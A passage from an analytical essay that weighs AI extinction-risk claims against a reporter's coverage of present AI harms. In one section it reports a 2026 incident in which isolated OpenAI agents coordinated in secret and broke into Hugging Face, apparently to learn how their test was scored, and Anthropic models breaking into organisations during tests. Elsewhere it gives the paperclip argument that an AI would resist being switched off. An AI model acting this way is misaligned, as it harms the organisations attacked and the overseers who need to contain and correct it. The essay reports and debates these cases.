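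The paper supports Maiberg's distrust of the industry's claims about itself, but it gives no reason to think the models weren't improving. A biased ranking can put competitors in the wrong order while they all improve. The fear of extinction depends mainly on how fast the best systems improve, whoever makes them.

### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Some critics of the industry think warnings about extinction are a form of advertising, since a product powerful enough to destroy the world should appeal to investors. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call the idea of an AI apocalypse "the narrative of Big Tech" in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes "doomers", who expect disaster, and "boosters", who expect great benefits, as two sides of the same coin. Both groups believe that powerful, autonomous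 AI is inevitable.

The technology writer Paris Marx has made a similar argument. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) reports that Marx called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more capable and makes more ordinary harms seem smaller. When Wennerberg asked at one of Marx's book talks why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

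Like these critics, Maiberg is suspicious of AI executives and interested in harm that has already happened. But the investors he blamed in 2024, Marc Andreessen and his firm a16z, disagree with the doomers. They want fewer restrictions on AI and have paid people to argue for this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were attacking the AI safety movement as "doomers".

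An account on X called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI, a group that campaigns for the industry without disclosing its donors, filed its founding papers. At first the account posted ordinary jokes. According to Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, it began attacking AI's critics around the time the group started campaigning publicly. The same day, an account for "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI, started posting about AI too, and the two accounts argued with each other. Lorenz and Johnston link several such accounts to a political committee associated with OpenAI and a16z. Johnston isn't neutral, because he runs a watchdog group that campaigns against OpenAI, but the matching dates are hard to dismiss as coincidence.

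Companies and their investors would have little reason to pay for ridicule of extinction talk if such talk were simply good for business. The safety movement also pays for publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The advertising theory explains some statements better than others. A chief executive who says his product will soon be smarter than almost everybody can attract investment, and a warning about China can help him get a rival's chips restricted. But a warning that leads to a compulsory pause would cost him money. A warning may also be true even if it helps the company.

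### Researchers who warn against their own interest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that two AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026). Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares became his to keep, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money.

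Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, had already left Google in 2023. The commentator Andrew Doyle reports that Hinton later put the odds of extinction at roughly 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", and said he planned to study poetry.

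Some of these people gave up more than others. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, within weeks, and Hubinger still works there. But Coxon and Hinton are hard to describe as salesmen for the companies they left. Wennerberg treats the predictions as the sincere beliefs of people the industry hasn't bought, which is the fairest reading of the resignations, but doesn't assess the predictions themselves.

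The researchers are sincere, but their estimates could still be wrong. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1 per cent a year. Hinton's range works out at about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent a year. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote in November 2026 that there was "maybe" a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally. His figure includes wars and released bioweapons that most people might survive, so it isn't directly comparable. None of the three can calculate a rate from past extinctions. People who already fear AI are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so alignment researchers' views may not represent those of AI researchers in general.

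### The argument for taking the risk seriously

The argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on these numbers. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will exceed human intelligence. He then argues that such a system could have goals that conflict with ours without hating anyone. The usual example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which eventually uses everything it can reach, including what people need to live. If the machine understood its situation, it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't make paperclips afterwards.

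The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander replies that he assumes only that a machine will keep improving until it surpasses people, not that it will be perfect or all-knowing. He adds that Pinker has doubted the next improvement at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019.

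Alexander has the stronger argument on whether progress will continue. Pinker's point still matters for the later steps, because a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still need months of laboratory work to make a weapon, which would give people time to notice. The argument also requires that the system have dangerous goals and defeat the people trying to stop it, and rising test scores don't establish either.

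### What the 2026 break-ins add

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored.

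That is uncomfortably close to the paperclip example. The agents had a narrow goal and no apparent wish to hurt anyone, but they broke into another company's computers to pursue it. The episode undermines any claim that AI systems coordinate in ways their makers didn't intend only in fiction. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

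Much of what is known about these incidents comes from the AI companies, which have reasons to make their failures look manageable or their models look impressive. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, published its own technical account, so the evidence for that attack doesn't come only from OpenAI. CSIS's notes on the incidents also list a letter to OpenAI from state attorneys general and a request for a briefing from the House Committee on Homeland Security.

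The break-ins are a long way from extinction. The agents were already running on OpenAI's computers, people contained them once they knew, and nobody died. A supporter of Bender and her colleagues could accurately call these ordinary failures of a company that ran dangerous software carelessly, but the same carelessness with more capable agents could do much more damage. Singal wrote that by the autumn OpenAI had announced it wouldn't release its newest model because of safety concerns. Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, had deleted WizardLM 2 only after the public could download it.

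### Present harm and extinction as rivals for attention

Critics like Marx fear that worrying about extinction will stop people from worrying about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Across three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

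This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it has limits. Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from months of news coverage, and the experiments measured what people worry about rather than what journalists or politicians do. If a newsroom of four reporters spends a week on Coxon's resignation, it has a week less to cover nudify apps. Fortune wrote that his message might be the first AI warning to reach a mainstream audience, and news organisations covered it heavily.

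Some remedies would help with only one kind of harm. A pause in training new models would not help the women whose pictures people put into nudify apps, because the image generators already exist, and a ban on nudify apps would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. But independent testing before release would help with both kinds of harm, and so would laws that make developers liable for damage they could have foreseen. In both Grok's undressing of women in January 2026 and the July attack, a large company failed to control a product it was running on its own computers.

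Maiberg's opinion that AI companies need pressure from regulators or the public is therefore compatible with fear that AI could cause human extinction. People could accept nearly everything he has reported whether they think that risk is real or imaginary. Those who think it is real could add that companies that couldn't stop their image generators from undressing women are unlikely to handle superintelligence safely. The two groups would disagree about how capable AI will become, which reporting on abuse can't settle.

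### What a beat built on abuse leaves out

Another objection to Maiberg's work is that a reporter who looks for abuse will always find it, so readers may get a distorted idea of how common it is and never learn what AI does well. His 2026 headlines give the objection some support. Judging by headlines and summary lines, three pages of his author archive list 19 news stories about AI. They include reports that Google employees are mocking their company's AI, that Amazon employees cheated on an internal AI leaderboard, that companies are restricting employees' use of AI because it costs too much, and that AI-generated 3D models are flooding a marketplace where almost nobody buys them.

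Only one of the 19 articles mentions a possible benefit of AI in its headline or summary. That article, about people who use AI to represent themselves in court, calls wider access to the courts "potentially good" but warns that the system may not cope with the extra cases. The full articles may contain praise that the headlines and summaries leave out, but a reader who only skimmed those would think that AI is mostly useless at work and mostly harmful elsewhere.

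His remarks about AI music show how the method can mislead. In September 2026 Maiberg wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that he was "shocked by how prevalent the issue is" whenever he looked into AI-generated songs that appear on Spotify under real artists' names. He said anybody who talked to musicians or clicked around for a while would quickly find hundreds of examples. Spotify has more than 100 million tracks, so even 1,000 fakes would be less than one in 100,000. The true number may be far higher, but the ease of finding examples isn't enough to estimate it. Even a low rate would still matter to musicians whose own pages contain fakes.

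The technology journalist Casey Newton has argued that AI sceptics play down the technology's capabilities at their own risk, according to an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The New Yorker's Joshua Rothman took a similar view. Newton was criticising sceptics in general, not 404 Media in particular. In the same article, the technology critic Max Read traced such shifts of mood to a cycle of hype and doubt that began with ChatGPT's release in 2022, and asked journalists to be precise about what they mean. Justin Maier made a more specific complaint in 2023, about 404 Media's figures for Civitai.

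Newton's warning has held up. Stories about faulty AI at work wouldn't have prepared anybody for agents that could coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. The stories and the warning can both be right, because AI systems are very uneven. A model that writes bad code for one company may find a security flaw at another.

The objection is much weaker against Maiberg's investigations of abuse. Nobody expects a reporter who exposes unsafe buildings to write about the safe ones, and learning that most people use image generators innocently doesn't help a woman whose neighbour has made a fake nude of her. Outside researchers later counted much of what he had described, and the Zurich team's data supported his general picture of Civitai. His claim that AI has brought no better products hasn't been checked in this way, and it needs checking more than his reporting on abuse does because it is about the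 whole economy.
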